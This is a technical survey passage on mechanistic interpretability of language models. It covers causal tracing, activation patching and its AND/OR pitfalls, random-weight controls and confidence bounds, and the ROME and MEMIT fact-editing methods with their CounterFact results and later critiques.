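Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers together because restoring single layers had almost no effect. If layers contributed independently, restoring several at once should have about the same effect as the sum of restoring each alone. Zhang and Nanda tested this at the last subject token. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Single layers showed only a weak peak, at layer 15.

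Some of this gap could arise because probability is a nonlinear function of the logits, so several small logit increases can raise probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. That can't be the whole explanation, because joint restoration typically exceeded the sum of the separate effects by at least 20% across combinations of corruption, measure and window size, including those that used logit difference instead of probability.

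Zhang and Nanda suggest two other causes. First, when only the output of layer 15 is clean, the MLP at layer 16 still reads a largely corrupted state and adds a corrupted output. A window restores both outputs, which keeps corrupted information from re-entering through the layers inside it. Second, several layers may together perform a computation that none can complete alone. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and only the second would support the idea that a group of MLP layers jointly recalls the fact.

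Even an effect measured for a single layer may not come from that layer alone. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the standard indirect effect includes interactions with the states of other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and are negligible where the model is almost linear between them. If a corruption moves activations further, as strong noise may, the effect in every cell of the map would therefore include more interaction.

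### Restoring and damaging in two small circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to explain why restoring states (denoising) and damaging them (noising) can identify different components.

Suppose two components, A and B, have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The AND circuit outputs 1 only if both are 1, while the OR circuit outputs 1 if at least one is.

| Circuit | Clean run (A = 1, B = 1) | Corrupted run (A = 0, B = 0) | Restore A only (A = 1, B = 0) | Damage A only (A = 0, B = 1) |
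|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0, no effect | 0, output lost |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1, output restored | 1, no effect |

In the AND circuit, restoring only A doesn't recover the output because B is still corrupted. A researcher who restores one component at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters, although the output needs both. Damaging either one disrupts the output and so reveals that it matters. In the OR circuit, restoring either component recovers the output, but damaging A alone has no effect because B still produces the output.

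The circuits also show that the effect of restoring a window can differ from the sum of the effects of restoring its parts separately. In the AND circuit, the separate effects of restoring A and B add up to 0, while restoring both has an effect of 1. In the OR circuit, the separate effects add up to 2, and restoring both again has an effect of 1. In GPT-2 XL, the window effects are larger than the sums, as an AND relation between MLP layers would produce.

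Restoring finds a place where the complete signal passes, but it can overlook the components that assembled the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Damaging any of these parts, including either word's embedding, breaks the answer. If the corrupted prompt changes both words, restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its restored value already contains the result of everything below it. Restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

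Real models contain both kinds of relation. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small for important connections, both by damaging connections and by restoring them. They labeled a connection AND if only damaging revealed it, OR if only restoring revealed it, and additive if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much harm as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little harm. Removing two additive connections did much more harm than removing one. The labels are still uncertain, because a connection near the threshold of one search can be mislabeled. Chen and colleagues try to limit such errors by keeping both searches to about the same number of connections.

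Patching one component at a time also gives little information about how two components interact. The 2026 paper *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* compares predictions from rival hypotheses about pairs of connected attention heads. In 171 of 185 cases, the mean squared difference between the predictions was more than ten times as large on states where both heads had changed as on states where only one had.

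### What a pair of prompts leaves out

In the AND circuit above, the corruption damaged both components. Suppose instead that A carries information about the landmark and B carries the information that the answer should be a city. Noise on "Space Needle" sets A to 0 but leaves B at 1. Restoring A alone now brings the answer back, even though the circuit needs both. Restoring B replaces a 1 with a 1, so its measured effect is zero.

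The same holds for any component whose activation is identical in both runs, however much the model depends on it. An empty cell in a map therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the state. To find B, a researcher would need a pair of prompts that keeps the landmark and changes the question. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest asking for the Colosseum's city in one prompt and its country in the other.

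In the John and Mary sentences, Zhang and Nanda found different parts of the circuit depending on which names they changed. When they changed the second "John", patching found most of the steering heads but missed at least two of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names and kept the second "John", most combinations of corruption and measure found all three name movers, but none found the steering heads. The model should copy one of the first two names, and the repeated name determines which.

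Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring a model with prompts that differ only slightly, because a small difference isolates what a component responds to. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle, damaging all the components outside it, and checking that the behaviour persists.

### Random networks as a control

Several methods for explaining neural networks return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that this problem is similar to one in a 2009 study, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

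A causal trace also tests many locations. If each of the 336 cells in the Space Needle map had a 5% chance of a false positive, we would expect about 17 of them. But correcting for multiple tests can't solve the larger problem, described by Méloux and colleagues, that several incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements.

They show this with an OR circuit. An input X is 0 or 1, A and B both copy it, and the output is A OR B. A researcher tests a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output still equals X. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both all pass perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since A and B are interchangeable. If the researcher instead sets A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. The corresponding test on B rules out the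 circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

Applied to causal tracing, the objection from Méloux and colleagues is mainly about interpretation. They accept that the indirect effect of a state has one definite value once a researcher has fixed the model, the prompts and the intervention. But they deny that a high value identifies the state as the location of the mechanism, because another state may also be sufficient.

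Their evidence about random networks is less direct, because none of it comes from a causal trace. They cite exhaustive searches of toy networks, which found many incompatible explanations even when the weights were random, and a proof about causal abstraction, a family of methods that match a network's states to the variables of a simple algorithm. Their own experiments test probes. In the language model BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies at any layer. In Vig and colleagues' patching study of gender bias, the total effect in the random-weights control was close to zero, as one would hope.

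The test that Méloux and colleagues propose applies the complete method to N randomised networks and compares their scores with the real one:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The choice of randomisation determines what the test can rule out. A GPT-2 XL with entirely random weights would not predict "Seattle", so a stronger result in the trained model is weak evidence about where that model recalls the fact. Researchers can instead reinitialise a single block of layers, apply a random rotation to the states at one layer, or use a partly trained version of the model. Méloux and colleagues themselves describe ruling out results that also appear in random networks as a low bar. They also want papers to specify which inputs and interventions a claim covers, state its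 uncertainty, and report every explanation that fits equally well.

Méloux and colleagues argue that the evidence has to single out one algorithm, even if the network really does implement only one and better methods will eventually find it. They exempt exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, so a trace can suggest which layers to study next without meeting this requirement, but a claim that those layers store the fact has to meet it.

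### Uncertainty in the estimate

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a remedy for the statistical part of the problem. A researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers, and then gives each patched run a score between 0 (no recovery) and 1 (full recovery). For n independent scores, the average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 145 scores give a margin of 0.11, and a margin of 0.05 takes 738 scores. These are worst-case margins, and scores that vary little allow narrower ones.

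The formula assumes that the researcher chose n beforehand. People often check results as they arrive and stop when the pattern seems clear, which makes false findings more likely. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often they are checked. In GPT-2 small, circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the John and Mary task recovered 96% to 97% of the clean behaviour on average. After 2,000 runs, a simple sequence had a margin of about 0.07, too wide to separate the circuits, while a version that adapts to the variation in the scores had a margin of about 0.005. The adaptive version needed 102 runs to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90%, while the simple version needed 1,875.

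Choosing the best of many components requires a further correction. The simplest is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For the 336 cells of the Space Needle map, this would make each interval from the formula about 60% wider. The correction matters most when a researcher picks the strongest cell after seeing the map, because part of that cell's lead is probably due to chance.

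Asiaee stresses that the intervals describe an estimate and can't establish that the proposed mechanism is right. They also can't show which measure to use. In tests on a network that recognises handwritten digits, under the strongest interventions, the agreement between the network and a simplified version of it was 0.674 by one measure and 0.578 by another, and the two intervals did not overlap. Similarly, the high MLP peak found with noise and the low one found by substituting another real subject could both have narrow intervals, and running more prompts would not bring the peaks closer together.

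## Rewriting a fact at the traced layer: ROME and MEMIT

Tracing leaves the weights unchanged, so Meng and colleagues tested their storage hypothesis by changing the weights of one layer. If a middle MLP layer stores facts about subjects, they should be able to calculate a change to it that makes GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris. The new answer should also appear when someone rephrases the prompt, and the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. They called the method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

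### The MLP layer as a memory

An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them. In GPT-2 XL, the first matrix expands the hidden state from 1,600 numbers to 6,400, and the function suppresses the negative ones. The second matrix, W, maps the result back to 1,600 numbers, which the layer adds to the running sum. If k is the vector of 6,400 numbers after the function and m is the layer's output, then m = Wk.

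Meng and colleagues treat k as a key and m as the value that W retrieves for it. In Geva and colleagues' version of this view, each neuron holds one memory, and its key is the input pattern that activates it. ROME uses an older model from 1972, the linear associative memory, in which a key is a pattern across all the neurons and one matrix holds many pairs at once. With the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V, the best W is the one that minimizes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². It satisfies

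W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

Any matrix can be described this way, so the key-value view provides a way to calculate an edit but doesn't by itself show that training stored facts as key-value pairs.

### The rank-one update

To insert a new pair (k\*, v\*), ROME looks for a matrix Ŵ that returns exactly v\* for k\* and otherwise disturbs the old pairs as little as possible:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

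Write C for K Kᵀ. The constraint brings in a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ, and the condition for the minimum becomes

Ŵ C = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix, W C = V Kᵀ, leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives the update, and the constraint then determines Λ:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the researcher wants and the value the layer currently returns. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of one vector. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. The edit has little effect on a subject if this number is close to zero for its key.

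A small example shows what C does. Suppose a memory with two-number keys has stored (1, 0) → (2, 0) four times and (0, 1) → (0, 1) once. W then has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the new key k\* = (1, 1), W returns (2, 1), but the desired value is (2, 6).

1. The gap v\* − Wk\* is (0, 5).
2. C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and its product with k\* is 1.25.
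3. Λ is (0, 5) / 1.25 = (0, 4).
4. The added matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 4), so Ŵ has rows (2, 0) and (1, 5).

The last column of the table gives the result of an update that ignores C and spreads the change evenly over both key entries.

| Key | Before | After ROME | After an update without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (2, 1) | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |
| (1, 0), stored four times | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 2.5) |
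| (0, 1), stored once | (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (0, 3.5) |

Both updates insert the new pair. ROME does most of its damage to the rare key, and its total squared error over the five stored pairs is 20, compared with 31.25 for the even update. Every key in this tiny memory overlaps with the edited one, but with 6,400 numbers per key there is far more room for keys that barely overlap.

Nobody has a list of the keys that a language model stored during training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample. They ran Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 keys from tokens of every kind. ROME therefore protects directions that are common in ordinary text rather than particular facts.

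### Choosing the key and the value

Meng and colleagues compute the key k\* by putting the subject's name after twenty short random texts, running the model on each, and averaging k at the last subject token in layer 18. The random texts make the key less dependent on what precedes the name. Without them, ROME's overall score on the benchmark described below falls from 89.2 to 86.1.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so nothing after the name can influence the key. "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle was designed by" therefore produce the same key at "le", the last token of the name. Because the model uses the same value for every question about the tower, replacing it could damage all of those answers.

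Gradient descent searches for the value, a vector that raises the probability of "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at the last subject token. A second term in the objective penalizes changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights. The rank-one formula then writes the key-value pair into W. One edit takes about two seconds on a workstation graphics card.

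The penalty doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

This procedure almost guarantees the new answer on the edited prompt, because the search selects a value that produces "Paris" and the update makes the layer return that value. Success on that prompt is therefore weak evidence for the memory hypothesis. Tests on rephrased prompts and other subjects are more informative.

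### Scores on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, the source of their tracing prompts, for such tests. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, such as one that moves a landmark to another city. GPT-2 XL initially gives most of the false answers a lower probability than the true ones. Three scores measure an edit:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt.
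- Generalization is the same share on rephrased prompts, two per record.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which the old answer is still the more probable one. After an edit to the Eiffel Tower, for example, the Louvre should remain in Paris.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. These are the results for 7,500 records, with each edit made separately on GPT-2 XL:

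| Method | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning here means ordinary gradient training on the new statement, limited to the second MLP matrix of one layer. The constrained version also caps how much each weight can change. MEND uses a separately trained network to predict the weight change. All the methods insert the statement almost every time, so efficacy hardly distinguishes them. Fine-tuning spreads the new answer to neighbouring subjects. Constraining it prevents much of that, but the edit then carries over poorly to rephrasings of the statement. ROME's specificity is 2.7 points lower than the unedited model's.

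The difference also appears in generated text. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted facts than text from constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent, which the automatic scores had not detected.

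By these scores, an edit succeeds if the new answer is only slightly more probable than the old one. On average, the new answer's probability is higher by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts and by 62.7 on rephrased ones, so the association carries over to other wordings, but less strongly.

### Edits at every layer and token

Meng and colleagues repeated ROME at each combination of layer and token role in GPT-2 XL to connect the edits with the traces. Edits work best at the last subject token, where both generalization and specificity peak in the middle layers. Generalization is highest at layer 18, close to the centre of the MLP effect in the averaged trace. At earlier or later tokens, edits generalize poorly, alter the model's output for other subjects, or both. Meng and colleagues conclude that they understand where and how the model stores factual associations.

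The match can be explained without assuming that the fact is stored at the edited layer. At "Space", the key can't distinguish the Space Needle from other names that begin the same way. After the name, the key also reflects the wording of the prompt, so the edit may fail when the prompt is rephrased. The last subject token is therefore the natural place to attach new information to the subject, whether or not the original fact was stored there.

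A similar argument applies to the layers. An edit in a very low layer may come before the model has combined the parts of the name, and an edit in a very high layer may come after attention has carried information about the subject to the end of the prompt. In the layers between, the model has identified the subject and later layers can still use what an edit adds. The sweep would find those layers even if the model got the city from somewhere else.

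The best layer to edit depends on the editing method as well as on the model. ROME worked best at the traced layers, but when Meng and colleagues searched for good fine-tuning settings for GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning worked best at layer 1 and the constrained version at layer 0.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time, and repeated edits interfere with each other. On GPT-J, it performs well for up to 10 successive edits and degrades from 32 onward. The follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (October 2022, conference version 2023), presents MEMIT, which calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers.

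In GPT-J, MEMIT changes the second MLP matrix in each of layers 3 to 8. Meng and colleagues chose this range by tracing 501 facts. Spreading the edit over six layers keeps the change to each matrix small.

The update within a layer resembles ROME's but drops the requirement that the layer return each new value exactly. It minimizes the combined squared error on old and new pairs:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

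K₁ contains the new keys as columns, R contains the gaps between the desired and current values, and C₀ is the estimate of C from ordinary text, multiplied by a weight for the old associations. In the two-number example, with C₀ equal to the earlier C, Δ has rows (0, 0) and (0.56, 2.22). The edited key now returns (2, 3.78), which is 56% of the way from the old value to the new one. The value for the common key changes by 0.56 instead of 1. MEMIT stores the new facts less accurately but does less damage to the old ones. This probably explains why ROME generalizes better when there are only a few edits.

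To spread a change over the layers, MEMIT works upwards:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector that produces the new answer when added to the hidden state at the last subject token after layer 8.
2. MEMIT edits layer 3 so that it supplies about a sixth of this vector for every fact.
3. It runs the model again, because the edit has changed the inputs to the higher layers, and measures how much is still missing.
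4. It edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remainder, layer 5 a quarter, and so on, until layer 8 supplies whatever is left.

If each layer hits its target, all six contribute equally, since a fifth of the remaining five sixths is again a sixth.

Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J:

| Method | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
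| No edit | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME scores no better than choosing at random between the old and new answers. The fine-tuned model scores better but produces highly repetitive text. MEMIT keeps the text close to normal and also works on GPT-NeoX-20B, with an overall score of 82.0. It lowers specificity on GPT-J by about ten points, so it does damage neighbouring facts at this scale.

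Meng and colleagues also inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer became the model's top prediction. MEMIT succeeded on 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of the rephrased ones.

### Edits that follow the name in one direction

Both methods attach the new association to a key that the model computes from the subject's name. A prompt such as "The tower built for Seattle's 1962 World's Fair is in" describes the Space Needle without naming it, so the model may not compute a similar key. The same is true when the prompt begins with the city and the model must supply the landmark.

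Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The ROME paper calls its edits "directional" because the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reverse statement about Seattle, so changing both takes two edits. The MEMIT paper makes the same point with "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook."

Niu and colleagues tested whether ROME's edits also hold in the reverse direction (symmetry) and for equivalent expressions (synonymy). ROME failed both tests. They conclude that it changes associations between tokens only superficially, and does so inconsistently across expressions that draw on the same knowledge.

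This is a serious objection to using ROME to change a model's output about the world. It counts less against the localization hypothesis, which concerns only recall from subject to object. If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, we should expect an edit to change only one of them. The failure on synonyms is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a memory of facts about an entity should also respond to the entity's other names.

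### Editing in 2025 and 2026

Success rates are lower in more realistic tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited Llama-2-7b-chat to correct questions it had answered wrongly, then let it answer freely. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. ROME (in a corrected version) reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. Two methods that add memory to the model pulled the average down. Much of the difference comes from the earlier tests' use of teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer while it predicts the later ones. Those tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any errors that followed.

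According to *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025), most methods that change weights struggle with facts about whole events, even when making one edit at a time. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines "superficial" edits, where a model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but returns to the old one when the prompt is designed to bring it out. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that edits in diffusion language models get worse as the new answer gets longer.

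Sequential edits remain a problem. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MEMIT and its successor AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 successive edits, but calculating all 10,000 jointly still worked. Liu and colleagues prove that when each update ignores the earlier ones, the bound on the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. Their remedy keeps a running sum over all past keys and, apart from rounding errors, matches the joint solution after every edit.

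Fine-tuning, the weak baseline of 2022, has since overtaken these methods on several measures. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that earlier studies had trained on each fact until the model learned it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. They instead passed through the whole set repeatedly in small batches. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the fine-tuned model gave the new answer on 99.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 71.9% for MEMIT and 94.3% for AlphaEdit. The fine-tuned model's average on general ability tests was almost unchanged at 57.1, while MEMIT's fell to 19.3. MEMIT did better on rephrased prompts, with 48.5% against 33.2%. The fine-tuning method also handled 100,000 edits on a model with 72 billion parameters.

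### What a successful edit proves

An edit shows that a layer can carry a new association that later layers use. It does not show that the old association was stored there. If attention weights in the upper layers raise the logit of "Seattle" by 5, an edit at layer 18 that raises the logit of "Paris" by 9 can outweigh their effect without changing those weights.

If an edit changes the model's answer about where the Space Needle is without changing its answers about other Seattle landmarks, the key at layer 18 must distinguish the Space Needle from those landmarks. This supports one part of the hypothesis, that the model has identified the subject by that layer.

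Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with editing success for individual facts. They note that a successful edit at a traced location doesn't show whether success rises with the strength of the trace, whether the change has to be made there, or whether another location would be better. Drawing conclusions about tracing from a successful edit therefore requires at least a comparison with edits at other locations.

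Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared truthfulness interventions at selected and random attention heads in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. They used probes to select the 16 heads that best separated true from false answers. Adding a standard steering vector at these heads made the model more truthful, while the same method at 16 random heads usually did little, which seemed to be good evidence for localization. But when they optimized the intervention at each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the selected one, and about as well as fine-tuning across the model. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were enough to achieve this on their own.

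ROME also optimizes its value vector, so the same doubt applies to it. However, truthfulness is a general tendency that interventions in many places might strengthen, while a factual edit has to single out one subject. The fine-tuning study by Yang and colleagues tested facts directly by training three models on 1,000 new facts, changing one layer or part of a layer at a time, for a total of 160 locations in Llama-3-8B. The models learned the facts almost perfectly at nearly every location, in attention as well as MLP layers. Successfully training a fact into a layer is therefore poor evidence that the fact is stored there. Generalization was at least more selective, with a peak in the early layers (roughly 3 to 8) and a smaller one around layers 20 to 25.

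A weight edit is also not fully independent of activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves that for any patch along a single direction of an MLP layer's key vector, a rank-one edit of the layer's second matrix produces the same change in output at the patched token. In the paper's experiments, replacing such patches with the equivalent edits made almost no difference to the predictions. So if a patch can succeed for a misleading reason, the corresponding edit can too.

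To reverse edits, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that sets a fixed selection of the edited weights to zero. In GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the weights in the edited matrix made the original answer more probable again for 82% of ROME edits not used in training. The mask can't contain the answers to those facts, so the model must still have had them. Holmov and colleagues also found that ROME's contribution to the new answer at the edited layer is about 35 times the usual size, and that attention in later layers amplifies it. They conclude that edits suppress old facts rather than overwrite them.

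The reversal doesn't show that the old fact is stored outside the edited matrix. ROME adds a matrix to W, so the edited matrix is a sum that still includes W. Subtracting the addition restores W, along with any fact it held. A mask that disables most of the addition could reverse the edit for the same reason.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old answers without changing the edited weights. They trained a prefix of 16 artificial embeddings on 1,000 edited facts and placed it before prompts about 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT, it restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of the held-out facts, compared with 49% for a prefix of ordinary text tokens. The prefix comes before the subject's name, so it may alter the key enough that the matrix returns something close to its old value.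 Alternatively, it may strengthen a route to the answer that bypasses the edited layers. Recovery rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

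## Testing whether tracing predicts where a fact can be edited

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, editing that layer should work better than editing another. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction one fact at a time in GPT-J. They took about a tenth of the CounterFact dataset and kept the 652 facts that the model completed correctly. They traced each fact, then edited it separately at nine of the model's 28 layers using ROME, which writes a new association into one MLP matrix.

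### Two scores for each fact and layer

For the traces, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at one token. They then divided the indirect effect by the total effect to get the fraction restored, which is the share of the lost probability that comes back.

GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of" and 0.001 when noise is added to the name. A restoration that raised the probability to 0.40 would recover 0.399 of the 0.922 lost, for a score of 0.43. Each layer's score is the highest among the tokens at that layer, so every fact has one curve over the layers.

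For the edits, they measured how far the new answer's probability rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

One edit in the data changes the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. If the probability of "Sweden" rose from 0.02 to 0.95, the score would be 0.93/0.98, or 0.95. This score is stricter than the 2022 efficacy score, which only compared the new answer's probability with the old one's.

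### Results for 652 facts

Many of the curves peak outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but part of this spread depends on the window's width. A ten-layer window centred on layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, while one centred on layer 1 covers only layers 1 to 5, so wide windows bias the peaks towards layer 5 over the layers below it. With narrower windows, some peaks move to the first and last layers. This edge effect can't explain the many peaks at layers 16 to 20.

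At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between trace strength and edit success is −0.13, so edits there worked slightly less well on facts with stronger traces. At most other layers the correlation is close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also pooled the layers and used regression to calculate how much of the variance in the rewrite score the layer and the tracing effect explain. The choice of layer alone explains 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explains 1.6%. Together they explain 94.8%, so the tracing effect adds almost nothing once the layer is known.

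Meng and colleagues had found that edits and traces both peak in the middle layers, but they compared averages over many facts. Averages can match even if the trace of an individual fact is useless for choosing a layer, as these invented scores for two facts show:

| | Trace, layer 6 | Edit, layer 6 | Trace, layer 20 | Edit, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Fact B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
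| Average | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On average, the trace is stronger at layer 6, and edits work better there too. But fact B's trace is entirely at layer 20, and the fact is still easier to edit at layer 6, so a researcher who followed its trace would choose the worse layer. In this example, some layers are better for editing than others, whichever fact is edited.

### A ceiling on the rewrite score

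ROME's average rewrite score is 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. These high scores limit what we can conclude from the statistics.

The 94.7% of variance explained by the choice of layer comes almost entirely from layer 28. ROME changes the MLP output at the last subject token, and no attention layer follows layer 28 to carry the change to the end of the prompt, so an edit there can hardly affect the answer. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a total variance of about 0.10 in the rewrite score. If layer 28 averages about 0 and the other eight layers about 0.98, that difference alone gives a variance of (1/9)(8/9)(0.98)², or 0.095. The 94.7% therefore shows little more than that edits to the last layer fail.

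The ceiling also affects the correlation at layer 6. When nearly every edit scores close to 1, a few partial failures can determine the sign of the correlation, so the −0.13 is weak evidence that a strong trace makes editing harder. Still, an average of 99% means that edits at layer 6 also succeeded on most facts with weak traces there, which is a problem for anyone who wants to choose a layer by tracing.

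Scores with more room to vary provide a fairer test. The paraphrase score applies the rewrite formula to rephrased prompts. For ROME, the choice of layer explains only 27.9% of the variance in this score, and adding the trace raises that only to 30.3%. The neighbourhood score measures whether predictions about similar subjects stay the same, and adding the trace raises its explained variance from 1.1% to 1.5%. When Hase and colleagues averaged all three scores, the average was somewhat negatively related to the trace at most layers, so these small increases in explained variance are no reason to edit where the trace is strong.

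The results were much the same with ten-layer windows, with traces taken only at the last subject token, and with facts from the question-answering dataset zsRE. Locating facts by setting MLP outputs to zero didn't predict editing success either. With the unscaled measures of the 2022 paper, the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006. In GPT-2 XL, adding the trace raised the explained variance of ROME's rewrite score from 69.8% to 69.9%. For MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning in GPT-J, the gain was at most 0.2 percentage points.

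Perhaps GPT-J spreads each fact over so many layers that an edit to any layer changes part of it. To test this, Hase and colleagues selected 74 facts with concentrated traces, in which at most three layers besides the peak reached half the peak's height. For these facts, adding the trace as a predictor raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%.

A trace of a single fact may also be too unstable to predict anything. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing and editing facts, reports that the trace linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris peaked at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Rewording a prompt about the Space Needle moved the peak from layer 18 to 14. The weights are the same for every wording, so a peak that moves by up to eight layers can't simply mark where the fact is stored. These are only two facts, and on a flat curve a small change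 in height can move the peak far. But if single traces are this noisy, we should expect them to correlate weakly with editing success, even if a fact's true location affects how well it can be edited.

### Making the edit resemble the trace

Tracing starts from a prompt with noise added to the subject and restores the correct answer, while a standard edit starts from the intact prompt and inserts a false answer. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing tasks that more closely resemble tracing. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the layer explains alone, then the percentage that the layer and the trace explain together.

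| Task | Aim, for the Space Needle | ROME | Fine-tuning of five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the standard task) | Make "Paris" likely | 94.7 → 94.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer from the noisy run likely | 29.4 → 31.0 | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Seattle" unlikely | 85.7 → 85.8 | 69.8 → 70.0 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Seattle" more likely | 88.0 → 88.0 | 42.4 → 43.6 |
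| Fact Forcing | Make "Seattle" likely when the name is noisy | 42.2 → 42.5 | 63.4 → 66.6 |

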